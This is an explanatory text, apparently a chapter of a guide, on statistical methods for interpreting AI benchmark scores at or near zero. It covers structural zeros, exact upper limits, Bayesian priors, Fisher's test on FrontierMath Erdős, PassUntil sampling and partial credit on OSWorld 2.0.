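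Epoch AI then picked ten problems at random from those that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none of them. This shows that GPT-5 wouldn't solve many of the unsolved problems with somewhat more attempts, but it doesn't show that the ten were impossible. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each with a 50% chance of success. Each attempt would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so a model would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving the problem. GPT-5 made 132 attempts at each of the ten problems, and there is an 88% chance that 132 attempts at a problem like the one in the example would all fail.

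Extra attempts with the same set-up also can't show whether a model would succeed with a different one. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other group of runs had solved. Epoch AI considers the likely reason to be that it was the only system in the comparison that could search the web. Those 14 problems may have been structural zeros for the other systems under their test conditions, even though nothing was wrong with the problems.

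This method works for FrontierMath because its answers are typically large numbers or complicated expressions, which a model is unlikely to guess. On a multiple-choice test, a model given enough attempts would pass every question by guessing.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

Some benchmarks start at zero by design. *ZeroBench* is a set of 100 questions about images, filtered to be "impossible" for the leading models of the time. When it came out in 2025, none of the 20 models tested got any question right on the first attempt. Questions chosen because models fail them will produce scores near zero even if the models can occasionally solve some of them, so the zeros are not enough to support the designers' conclusion that the test was beyond the models of the day.

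Suppose a designer has 200 candidate questions. A model never solves 100 of them and solves each of the others with probability 0.2. The designer runs the model once on every question and removes those it gets right, which leaves about 180 questions and a score of 0%. If the same model takes the test again, its expected score is about 9%, because it can sometimes solve about 80 of the remaining questions. If the designer instead kept only the questions that the model failed five times out of five, its expected score on the next attempt would be about 5%.

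Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. It can make the first model released after such a benchmark look like a breakthrough. The new model gets a fresh attempt at every question, while the older models keep the zeros that the designer used to choose the questions. For a fair comparison, an evaluator should rerun the older models on the final set of questions.

On *ZeroBench*, the best scores over the following year reached 6% for pass^5 and 19% for pass@5. The 6% is strong evidence of real progress. A model with a 20% chance of answering a question correctly has only a 0.03% chance of doing so five times in a row, so questions that got through the filter by luck can't explain six such results. The 19% is harder to interpret because the 0% at release was for pass@1 and pass^5, and a model can fail every question on its first attempt and still solve several within five.

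Filtering also raises the share of broken questions. If 5% of the candidates have wrong answer keys and a model solves 80% of the sound ones, removing everything it solves leaves a test in which 21% of the questions are broken. Later models could never get full marks, and their progress would seem to stall early. Other researchers have since checked the *ZeroBench* questions to reduce errors. Such checks matter more for a filtered benchmark than for an ordinary one.

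### Two models of extra zeros

After this sorting, an evaluator may still want to estimate how many of the remaining unsolved tasks are impossible for the model. Let c be the number of passes in n attempts at a task. The *zero-inflated binomial* model assumes that a share π of the tasks are structural zeros and that the model passes each of the others with the same probability p:

P(c = 0) = π + (1 − π)(1 − p)^n

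P(c) = (1 − π) C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n−c), for c ≥ 1

The first line adds the structural and sampling zeros together.

The *hurdle* model uses one probability, h, for all the zeros, whatever their cause, and describes the tasks with at least one pass separately:

P(c = 0) = h

P(c) = (1 − h) C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n−c) / (1 − (1 − p)^n), for c ≥ 1

The division makes the probabilities add up to 1 after the zeros are removed. *Zero-inflated and hurdle models*, part of the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, gives both models for another count distribution, the Poisson, and notes that they extend to others. It adds that the hurdle model can describe data with too few zeros as well as too many.

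The zero-inflated model fits a benchmark that probably contains both impossible tasks and tasks that the AI model solves occasionally. Read literally, the hurdle model fits when one separate obstacle causes every zero. For example, an agent might fail every attempt without a working login but almost always pass at least once with one. Hard benchmarks rarely work like this, but the hurdle model is still a convenient way to describe which tasks an AI model ever solves and how reliably it solves them, without deciding what caused the zeros.

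*A General Framework for Modelling Zero Inflation* (Haslett, Parnell and Sweeney, 2018) explains that zeros in a hurdle model contain no information about p. In a zero-inflated model, some zeros do, but nobody knows which. When all tasks share the same parameters, the two models are equivalent, with h = π + (1 − π)(1 − p)^n. A good fit therefore can't show which explanation of the zeros is true.

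### What the zero counts can't settle

Model A, one of the two invented models from earlier, never solves 90 of its 100 tasks and solves each of the other 10 with probability 0.2. It fits the zero-inflated binomial exactly, with π = 0.9 and p = 0.2. If it attempts each task ten times, about 91 tasks will have no passes: the 90 it can't solve and about one that it can solve but failed on all ten attempts.

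As in the earlier example of 91 unsolved tasks, a single success probability of 2% predicts too few zeros. A beta distribution with the same average, and parameters of about 0.054 and 2.65, can match the observed number without any structural zeros.

| Passes in ten attempts | Tasks expected: Model A | Tasks expected: 2% on every task | Tasks expected: beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.1 | 81.7 | 91.2 |
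| 1 | 2.7 | 16.7 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 4 or more | 1.2 | under 0.1 | 1.7 |

The number of zeros rules out the 2% model fairly convincingly but can't distinguish Model A from the beta distribution. The tasks with passes help a little, because Model A predicts more tasks with two or three passes and the beta distribution predicts more with one. But there are only about nine such tasks, and data from Model A would typically favour Model A over the beta distribution by a factor of only about four. Haslett and colleagues note that several researchers have built more variation into their models because of the same difficulty in telling zero inflation apart from ordinary variation.

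The two descriptions predict very different results from further attempts. With 100 attempts per task, Model A would still solve only its 10 possible tasks, while the beta distribution predicts about 19 tasks with at least one pass. With 1,000 attempts, it predicts about 28. An evaluator who can run the extra attempts can therefore test one description against the other.

Even this wouldn't prove that a particular task is impossible. Under the beta distribution, about half the tasks have a success probability below one in a million. By definition, these tasks aren't structural zeros, but no realistic number of attempts would distinguish them from tasks that are.

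Ecologists face the same problem. A plant may be missing from a plot because it can't grow there or because it hasn't yet spread that far. Tang, Frye and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-inflated Beta distribution regression modeling*, found that their data could only weakly separate the two causes. They needed outside information, such as an ecologist's judgement of how suitable the plots were for the species.

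An audit can help estimate how many of a benchmark's zeros are structural. If reviewers check a random sample of 30 unsolved tasks and find that 12 have wrong answer keys, that is direct evidence that around 40% of the unsolved tasks are structural zeros, though a sample of 30 leaves a wide margin of error. Finding few wrong keys wouldn't show that the other tasks are within the model's reach, because a sound task can still be impossible for it.

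Once an audit has removed most of a benchmark's broken tasks, the true share of structural zeros may be close to zero, where standard statistical methods can fail. Shedden and Ekvall (2026) simulated a zero-inflated Poisson model in *Near-boundary asymptotics for profile score statistics* and found that one common type of 95% confidence interval contained the true value as little as 79% of the time. Intervals based on the likelihood ratio contained it at least 94.7% of the time, so they are the safer choice for a benchmark with few broken tasks.

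## Putting limits on a success rate after few or no successes

A model can score 0% even when every task is sound and its true success rate is above zero. But 100 failures in a row make a high rate implausible, and an evaluator can calculate an upper limit for it.

### Why the usual error bar disappears

A 95% *confidence interval* comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated evaluations. The usual method calculates the pass rate r over n attempts and extends the interval 1.96 standard errors on either side of it, where the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n). With no passes, r and the standard error are both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0% even after only three attempts, though three failures can't prove that a model never succeeds. With one pass in 100, the interval runs from −0.95% to 2.95%, but a success rate can't be negative.

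*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested this method on simulated evaluations with known success rates. With 100 questions, the method's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The simulated rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so few were near 0, where the method does much worse. If the true rate is 1%, all 100 attempts fail 37% of the time, and the interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time.

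A larger benchmark doesn't necessarily fix this. The paper's full title warns against using the method with "fewer than a few hundred datapoints", but a model with a true success rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of failing all of 1,000 attempts. When the true rate is near zero, the expected number of successes matters more than the number of attempts.

The *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, fails for the same reason, since resampling a list of zeros only produces more zeros. Bowyer and colleagues found that both methods produced zero-width intervals for real results on 15 competition mathematics problems. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also warns against the bootstrap for evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

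### The exact upper limit

A model with success probability p fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all n independent attempts at a task, the 95% upper limit on its success probability is the value p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Any higher probability would produce n straight failures less than 5% of the time. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. The limit is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

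The exact limit is 26% after 0 passes in 10 attempts, 3.0% after 0 in 100, and 0.30% after 0 in 1,000. The rule of three gives 30% for 10 attempts and is almost exact for 100 and 1,000. To lower the limit to 0.1%, an evaluator needs 2,995 attempts with no passes. Even then, someone who can make many thousands of attempts could succeed often.

The *Clopper–Pearson* interval extends this reasoning to any number of passes. Its one-sided 95% upper limit is the success rate at which the observed number of passes or fewer would have a 5% chance of occurring. That limit is 3.0% after no passes in 100 and 4.7% after one. Software often gives the two-sided version, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end and raises the upper limit for no passes in 100 to 3.6%. Evaluators should say which version they used.

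Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. That is a reasonable precaution for a program that chooses among many tests, but the exact limit doesn't need a minimum sample size. After 0 successes on 10 items, the upper limit of 26% is still valid, though too high to be much use.

### Wilson and Bayesian limits

The *Wilson* interval differs from the usual method only in its standard error, which it calculates from each candidate success rate instead of the observed pass rate. The interval therefore doesn't shrink to zero width when no attempts succeed.

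A Bayesian analysis starts with a *prior*, a distribution describing how plausible each success rate is before seeing the results. The uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, while the Jeffreys prior gives more weight to rates near 0 and 1. After n failures and no successes, the mean of the updated distribution is 1/(n + 2) with the uniform prior and 0.5/(n + 1) with the Jeffreys prior.

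| One-sided 95% upper limit | 0 of 10 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 26% | 3.0% | 0.30% |
| Wilson | 21% | 2.6% | 0.27% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 24% | 2.9% | 0.30% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 17% | 1.9% | 0.19% |

For an upper limit after no passes, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) method is a better choice than the Wilson or Bayesian intervals that Bowyer and colleagues recommend. They prefer these because Clopper–Pearson intervals are usually wider than necessary. But the Wilson limit after ten failures in ten attempts is about 21%, and a model with a success rate just above that fails all ten attempts about 9% of the time. The Wilson limit would be too low each time. No limit below the exact one keeps the error rate to 5% or less for every success rate.

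The choice of prior strongly affects the estimated success rate when there are no successes. After 0 successes in 10 attempts, the posterior mean is 8.3% with the uniform prior and 4.5% with the Jeffreys prior. After 0 in 1,000, the estimates are 0.10% and 0.05%. The gap is much smaller in percentage points, but the uniform prior still gives about twice the estimate. This matters when testing whether a new model is twice as good as an old one, because the choice of prior alone can change an estimate by a factor of two.

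The usual two-sided Bayesian interval also has a misleading lower limit when no attempt passes. With a uniform prior and 0 successes in 10 attempts, the lower limit is 0.23%. This looks like evidence that the model can sometimes succeed, but it comes from the prior alone.

The estimate also depends on whether the prior applies to each question or to the benchmark's average rate. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues) puts a separate uniform prior on the success probability of each question and then averages the estimates. The paper proves that this ranks models in the same order as the plain pass rate, but the estimates can be far too high when success rates are near zero. With one attempt per question, each failed question gets an estimate of 1/3, so a model that fails all 100 questions on a benchmark would get an estimated success rate of 33%, with a 95% interval of roughly 29%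 to 38%. This happens because 100 separate uniform priors together put high probability on an average close to 50%. A single uniform prior on the benchmark's average rate avoids this.

Hariri and colleagues also suggest using an older model's results as a prior for its successor. In their simulations, a small amount of old data helped to rank the new models correctly, but 16 old runs per question eventually made the rankings worse than using no old data. This risk is clear when neither model has succeeded. If an old model fails all 100 of its attempts and a new one fails all ten of its own, the new results and a uniform prior give an upper limit of 24% on the new model's success rate. Adding the old failures lowers the limit to 2.7%, but this assumes that the new model is no better than the old one.

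### Tasks and attempts are different sample sizes

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of 100 tasks and fails all 1,000 times. Each task has only ten attempts, so the upper limit on its success probability is 26%. The upper limit on the average success probability over these 100 tasks is 0.30%.

The limit on the average success rate holds even if the tasks differ in difficulty, because unequal success probabilities make 1,000 straight failures less likely for a given average. If each of 100 tasks had a success probability of 0.003, a model that attempted each task 10 times would fail all 1,000 attempts about 5% of the time. If one task had a probability of 0.3 and the other 99 had 0, the average would be the same, but the chance of failing every attempt would be 0.7^10, or 2.8%.

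The results are much weaker evidence about new tasks. If a model always solves 3% of the tasks in a large collection and never solves the rest, a random sample of 100 has about a 5% chance of containing none that it can solve. The model would then fail every attempt, whether it made ten per task or ten thousand. The upper limit for the average over the whole collection is therefore 3.0%, the same as with a single attempt per task.

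Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, takes this wider view. He treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population", because evaluators usually want to measure an underlying skill. With m tasks and n attempts at each, the variance of the pass rate is

(V + W/n) / m

V is the variance of success probability across tasks, and W is the average variance of a single attempt's result around its task's success probability. Extra attempts per task shrink only the W term, so eventually the evaluator needs more tasks to reduce the uncertainty further.

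Model A, the invented model that solves each of 10 tasks with probability 0.2 and never solves the other 90, has V = 0.0036 and W = 0.016. When its pass rate is used to estimate performance on new tasks, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points with one attempt per task and 0.72 with ten. More attempts on the same 100 tasks cannot bring it below 0.6. If the estimate is only for those 100 tasks, V is left out, and the standard error is 0.4 points with ten attempts per task and approaches zero as attempts increase.

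A common mistake is to treat the 1,000 attempts as 1,000 separate questions, which gives 0.44 points for Model A. That figure is slightly too large for the original tasks and much too small for new ones. Ye cites a study of repeated code evaluations in which such intervals were about twice as wide as they should have been for the fixed problems and about half as wide as they should have been for new ones.

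Ye recommends the fixed view for comparing models on a published benchmark, and the population view when the tasks represent a wider kind of work. But the population view assumes that the tasks are a random sample, and benchmark designers rarely choose tasks at random. If they chose tasks that were easy to grade, for example, a limit of 3.0% applies at best to other tasks that are easy to grade.

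Related tasks reduce the effective sample size further. Suppose the 100 tasks are 20 groups of five variants, and a model that can solve one variant can solve all five. Then there are only 20 independent tasks, and the limit for new groups is 14%. Miller recommends a correction for grouped questions, which tripled the standard error on one real benchmark. But the correction also gives a standard error of zero when every score is zero, so the evaluator has to calculate the exact limit from the number of groups.

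### When whole runs go well or badly

All these limits assume that attempts are independent once the task and the set-up are fixed. In *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, Buran and Čadek found that repeated evaluations often vary more than this assumption predicts, especially for agents. They studied a mathematics competition and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. Allowing for the extra variation barely changed the ranking of models, but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

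When attempts aren't independent, an upper limit on a success rate near zero can be far too low. Suppose an agent depends on a web service that works properly on one day in five. The agent passes 10% of attempts on those days and none on the others, so its average success rate is 2%. If 100 attempts each took place on a different day, the chance that all of them failed would be 13%. If they all took place on the same day, it would be 80%. After 100 failures on one day, the evaluator would report an upper limit of 3.0%, despite having only one observation of whether the service works.

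Differences between runs make a long string of failures more likely, unlike differences between tasks, which make one less likely. Evaluators can reduce the problem by spreading attempts over separate days and fresh installations. If they can't, the cautious choice is to use the number of separate runs as n.

### The share of tasks a model can ever solve

Benchmark data can give a lower limit on the share of tasks a model could solve given enough attempts, but almost never a useful upper limit.

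If a model passes a task even once, its chance of success on that task is above zero. The share of tasks it passes at least once is therefore a lower limit on the share it can solve, with no margin of error. This assumes that no pass came from a grading mistake, and it counts lucky guesses as solutions.

Ye analyzed two related models that had each answered 1,060 mathematics problems 128 times. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved 89.1% of the problems at least once. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which developers made by training that model further, solved 87.1%. The upper limit on the share of problems that either model could ever solve is 100%, because a model that fails a problem 128 times could still have a success probability of up to 2.3% on it. The results therefore can't show whether the extra training reduced that share.

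Questions about a specific success rate are easier to answer. The extra training did increase the share of problems solved at least half the time. Ye's 95% intervals for that share were 56.9% to 65.3% for the first model and 67.0% to 72.4% for the second.

The same approach works when there are no passes, as with the model that failed ten attempts at each of 100 tasks. If three of the tasks had a success probability of 10%, the model would have failed all 30 attempts at them only 4% of the time. So, with 95% confidence, at most two tasks have a success probability of 10% or more. By the same calculation, at most 29 have a probability of 1% or more. But all 100 could have a probability of 0.1%, because a model with that probability on every task would fail all 1,000 attempts 37% of the time.

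### Two solved problems against none

FrontierMath Erdős is a benchmark of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all open in August 2026. To pass, a model must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

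| | Passes | Usual 95% interval | Exact two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 68 | −1.1% to 7.0% | 0.4% to 10.2% |
| Each of the other four | 0 of 68 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 5.3% |

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, uses error bars of one standard error. The usual formula gives these bars zero width for the four models that scored 0%. The exact intervals overlap, and each of those four models could have a success rate above Astra's score of 2.9%.

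Fisher's exact test compares two models directly. Astra had the only two passes in the models' 136 combined attempts, and Sol had none. If the models were equally good, a split this uneven would occur about half the time, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.50. With Sol at zero, Astra would have needed six passes for a p-value below 0.05.

Bowyer and colleagues consider Fisher's test too cautious for small samples and prefer a Bayesian comparison. With uniform priors, this gives an 88% probability that Astra has the higher success rate, which is suggestive but far from conclusive. Matching the results problem by problem, as Miller recommends when models answer the same questions, doesn't help either. The models differed on only two problems, and an exact test on those also gives a p-value of 0.50.

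Comparing Astra's 2 of 68 with the other four models' combined 0 of 272 gives a p-value of 0.04, which overstates the evidence that Astra is better because Astra was singled out after it came first. If all five models were equally good, there would be about a 20% chance that both passes would go to the same model, whichever one it was.

Astra's two solutions are still valid, because the proof checker accepted both its disproof of one conjecture and its proof of another. The mathematician Thomas Bloom selected only problems whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced them. One correct proof is enough to show that an AI system can solve such a problem for under $300. The p-value of 0.50 applies to a different claim, that Astra succeeds more often than Sol.

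It's also unclear which other problems the interval of 0.4% to 10.2% applies to. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) say in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Bloom's selection from 652 open problems was personal and that another mathematician would have chosen differently. The problems also aren't fully independent. Seven concern Sidon sets, sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and one new insight could conceivably solve all seven. Three other conjectures are rival answers to the same question.

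Epoch AI made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the set-up. Across all attempts, Astra solved the two problems it had originally solved six times out of six and four times out of four, and never spent more than $271 on a solution to either. It also solved three other problems in some attempts, but each of those solutions cost more than $300. If Astra took the benchmark again under the original rules, it would probably score close to 2 of 68. Its score on these particular problems is much less uncertain than its success rate on new ones.

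These attempts also suggest a way to compare the models with fewer runs. Running Sol several times on the two problems that Astra reliably solves would reveal more about the difference between them on those problems than running both models once more on all 68. If Sol failed all three attempts at the problem that Astra solved six times out of six, Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.012, provided that both models had the same budget and set-up. Epoch AI would be choosing the problem because Astra had solved it, so a strict comparison should leave out Astra's original pass.

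The zeros are even weaker evidence of what AI systems could do with other resources. By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month.

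## Measuring improvement below the floor

If an old model and a new one each fail all 100 tasks, each gets the same upper limit of 3.0% on its success rate. To see whether the new model is better, an evaluator needs a finer measurement than one pass or fail per task. The main options are to make many more attempts, to measure the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, or to give credit for parts of a task.

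### Sampling until the model passes

A hundred attempts are more than enough for a task that a model solves half the time, but far too few for one that it solves once in 10,000 tries. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, therefore let the number of attempts vary from task to task. Their method, *PassUntil*, works like this:

1. Choose a number of passes, r, and a maximum number of attempts.
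2. Sample one answer and grade it immediately.
3. Repeat until r answers have passed or the attempts run out.
4. Estimate the success probability as r/K, where K is the number of attempts made.

The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all tasks. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and allowed up to 10,000 attempts per problem on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, and up to 100,000 on other tests. This was practical because their models were tiny, with between 0.03 and 2.4 billion parameters. The "infinite resolution" in the paper's title would require unlimited attempts. A task that a model fails 100,000 times still gets a 0, and by the rule of three, the upper limit on the model's success probability is 0.003%.

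Hu and colleagues used these small success rates to forecast the score of a larger model. If the loss on each token falls as a power of model size N, the success probability is roughly

P = exp(−c × N^(−α))

where c and α are constants for the task. Then log(−log P) is a straight line when plotted against log N. They fitted such lines to six models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the HumanEval score of the 2.4-billion-parameter model before training it.

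A single line fitted to the whole benchmark predicted 6.55%, but the actual score was 5.99%. The error arose partly because problems improve at different speeds. On one problem, the success rate rose from 0.4% for the smallest model to 80% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On another, the three smallest models never passed, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model passed 0.8% of the time. Fitting a separate line to each problem gave a forecast of 5.987%. For problems with too few passes to fit a line, Hu and colleagues estimated the success rate from the model's loss on the reference solution.

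This forecast was off by only 0.05% of the actual score, the smallest error among four forecasts made with the same method. The others were 3% too high on HumanEval for a second series of models with different training data, 2% too high on a test of date reasoning, and 19% too high on a test of naming films from emojis. Even 10,000 attempts at each HumanEval problem could leave a standard error of about 0.3% of the score, so an error of 0.05% is partly luck. The target model was also only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used to make the forecast, so the extrapolation was short.

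### Faster improvement than the formula predicts

PassUntil didn't make every ability predictable. Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks with unusual patterns, such as rewriting 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. In five of them, success rose smoothly with model size but faster than the formula allows, a pattern they call *accelerated emergence*, so a forecast from the smaller models would have been too low. In the other three, one or two of the smallest models never passed in 100,000 attempts, so the curves lacked the data points that were most needed.

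All-or-nothing scoring of several steps doesn't explain the acceleration. Hu and colleagues prove that if the success rate on each step follows the formula, the success rate on the whole chain follows it or grows more slowly, because the hardest step eventually limits it. They suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for solving a task, and that a better one takes over as the model grows. A curve based on two mechanisms fit the data better, but it had twice as many adjustable constants. This support is weak because there were only 20 questions per task and at most seven model sizes, and Hu and colleagues call their own test superficial.

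### Why r/K is too high

Hu and colleagues show that r/K is the *maximum-likelihood* estimate, the success probability that makes the observed number of attempts most likely. But it is too high on average. With r = 1, the average estimate for a task with success probability p is

p × ln(1/p) / (1 − p)

For p = 0.001, this comes to 0.0069, about seven times the true value. Most estimates are closer to the true value than that. Half the time, the first pass comes within 693 attempts, which gives an estimate of at least 0.0014. A few runs that pass very early raise the average. The model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing on its first attempt, which gives an estimate of 100%, and this alone adds 0.001 to the average.

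| True success probability | Average estimate with r = 1 | Average estimate with r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 17% |
| 1% | 4.7% | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.69% | 0.20% |
| 0.01% | 0.092% | 0.020% |

Adding more tasks doesn't remove the bias, because the estimate for every task is too high on average. The bias also makes progress look smaller. With r = 1, a tenfold improvement from 0.1% to 1% looks like a sevenfold one.

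An evaluator who stops at the r-th pass, on attempt K, should wait for at least two passes and estimate the pass rate as (r − 1)/(K − 1) instead of r/K. The last attempt is always a pass, because that is when the evaluator stops, so it carries no information about how often the model passes. Leaving it out makes the estimate right on average. If the second pass comes on attempt 4,000, the estimate is 1/3,999, or 0.025%, whereas r/K gives 0.05%. One pass isn't enough, because the corrected formula then gives 0 whenever K is more than 1. If the attempts run out before the r-th pass, the evaluator should use the plain pass rate for that task.

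If sampling stops after two passes (r = 2) and the true success probability is 0.001, the standard deviation of the corrected estimate is about 2.4 times the true value. Waiting for ten passes reduces the standard deviation to about a third of the true value, but takes 10,000 attempts on average. If only the benchmark average matters, r = 2 may be enough, because the errors on different tasks partly cancel.

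The published results may be less biased than the description of the method suggests. Hu and colleagues list success rates for two HumanEval problems, all multiples of 1/1,600. One is 0.797, which does not equal 1/K or 2/K for any whole number K. The rates probably come from a fixed 1,600 attempts, which would make them unbiased.

### Lucky guesses

A method that can detect one real success in 100,000 attempts will also detect one lucky guess in 100,000. In the emoji test, a model passed if the film's title appeared anywhere in its output. Some titles are common words, such as *It*, and small and large models got these right about equally often. Hu and colleagues removed 9 of the 50 puzzles for this reason. They also removed 3 of 50 date questions that contained their own answers.

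They don't use PassUntil for multiple-choice tests, which a model can pass by guessing. Guessing can also inflate success rates on questions with short answers, though by less. If the answer is a three-digit number, a model that picks one at random passes once in 900 attempts on average, and PassUntil would report a success rate of about 0.1%. An evaluator can estimate the guessing rate by grading a model's answers to one question against the answer key for another. A success rate that isn't clearly above the guessing rate is no evidence of ability.

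### The probability of the correct answer

At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the correct answer gives the model's probability of writing that answer. An evaluator can therefore measure a probability of one in a billion without making a billion attempts. The logarithm of this probability is the *log-likelihood*, which is the cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed.

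The probability of one reference answer is only a lower limit on the chance of passing. Hu and colleagues point out that a problem may have several correct solutions, and that even a single solution can be divided into tokens in several ways. GPT-4's tokenizer, for example, can produce the text "123" from three different sequences of tokens. On programming problems, where a correct program can take many forms, the limit may be far below the actual chance of passing.

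Log-likelihood usually improves steadily with training, but this doesn't make accuracy easy to predict. A year after the "mirage" paper on emergent abilities, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, examined where the link with training compute breaks down. They tested five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the score was correlated with compute across the models in a family, using a series of scores:

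1. the log-likelihood of the correct option;
2. its probability among all possible texts;
3. its share of the total probability that the model gives to the listed options;
4. accuracy, which records only whether that share is the largest.

On ARC Challenge, a question-answering benchmark unrelated to ARC-AGI, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when scored by log-likelihood. Converting the log-likelihood to a probability didn't change rank correlations, since it leaves the models in the same order. But after the third step, that share fell to 40%, and it fell further when the researchers scored accuracy. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

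On a multiple-choice question, a model can give the correct option a higher probability and still do worse, because accuracy also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a small model gives the correct option a probability of 1% and the only wrong option 0.5%, while a larger model gives them 2% and 3%. The correct option's probability has doubled, but its share of the two options' combined probability has fallen from 67% to 40%, so the larger model gets the question wrong. A forecast of accuracy therefore has to account for the probabilities of the wrong options too.

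The Brier score doesn't fix this. It made some jumps disappear in the "mirage" paper, but a smooth curve isn't necessarily predictable. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the Brier score was no better correlated with compute than the correct option's share, because both depend on the same comparison.

Outside evaluators often can't use log-likelihood, because companies that sell access to closed models generally don't provide the probability of a text the user chooses. If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the answer also depends on the reasoning it happened to write.

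Long agent tasks may have no meaningful text to score. Suppose a task takes 300 steps, with two equally good actions at each step, and a model always picks one of the two at random. It succeeds every time, but the probability of any particular successful route is about 10^(−90). The model would seem almost certain to fail unless an evaluator could add up the probabilities of all the routes.

### Partial credit on long tasks

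Sampling agents repeatedly is also expensive. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and collaborators, is a benchmark of 108 office and computer workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. One attempt at one task by Claude Opus 4.8 costs about $72, so 1,000 attempts at every task would cost about $7.8 million.

The benchmark instead divides each task into checkpoints, 27 on average, and scores how many the final result meets. ZeroBench's subquestions and the milestones in simulated cyberattacks serve a similar purpose. *RSIAgent* (2026), which tests an agent on part of OSWorld 2.0, gives formulas for two measures based on task scores between 0 and 1. The partial score is the average over tasks, and the completion rate is the share of tasks with a score of exactly 1.

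The partial score therefore includes the completed tasks. To see progress on the others, an evaluator can subtract the completion rate and divide by the share of unfinished tasks, as in the last column here:

| Model, in its best-scoring set-up | Tasks completed | Partial score | Partial score on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | 38% |
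| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 36% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 4.6% | 22.1% | 18% |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | 19% |

Partial credit helps distinguish models near the floor. Sonnet 4.6 completed nine tasks and Kimi 2.6 completed five, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap between their partial scores, 41.5% and 22.1%, is much less likely to be chance.

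Partial credit is less useful for predicting which model will finish more tasks. GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 but completed about six fewer tasks. When both Opus models were limited to one action per step, the partial score barely changed between versions, from 49.1% to 49.3%, while the number of completed tasks rose from 15 to 20. An evaluator who relied on partial credit would have expected no improvement. Differences of five or six tasks could be luck, so these comparisons don't prove that partial credit predicts completion poorly, but they give little reason to rely on it for that.

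*OSWorld 2.0* goes further and claims that "Extra inference buys partial credit, not completion". Its figures don't support this very well. Opus 4.8 used about six times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5 and scored about five points higher on partial credit, but nearly eight points higher on completion. Since these are different models, the comparison can't show what extra tokens would do for either one.

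None of the models in that analysis completed a task that takes a person more than 163 minutes, even though their partial scores on long tasks stayed high. Some of these zeros may be sampling zeros, but partial credit can also rise when a model has no chance of finishing.

Suppose an expense-claim task has 27 equally weighted checkpoints, and seven of them depend on noticing an email that arrives halfway through. An agent that never checks for new mail can improve from 10 checkpoints to 20, which raises its partial score from 37% to 74%, but its probability of finishing the task stays at 0. The increase in partial score is not evidence of progress on the skill the agent still needs, which is checking for new mail.

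A more direct test is to check whether, among the tasks an older model failed, its successor completes more of those where the older model's partial score was high than of those where it was low. If it doesn't, the checkpoints measure something other than progress towards completion. Evaluators can also report the hardest checkpoints separately, so that easy ones don't hide a lack of progress on them.

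Checkpoints can also reward the wrong result. In one example from *OSWorld 2.0*, the task is to find the shortest walking route, but a grader that checks only the places along the way would also accept a driving route. The benchmark's designers looked for such loopholes by hand, with adversarial tests and in the records of real runs. Another simple check is to run an agent that does nothing or only opens the right files. Its score is the real floor for partial credit, which may be above 0.

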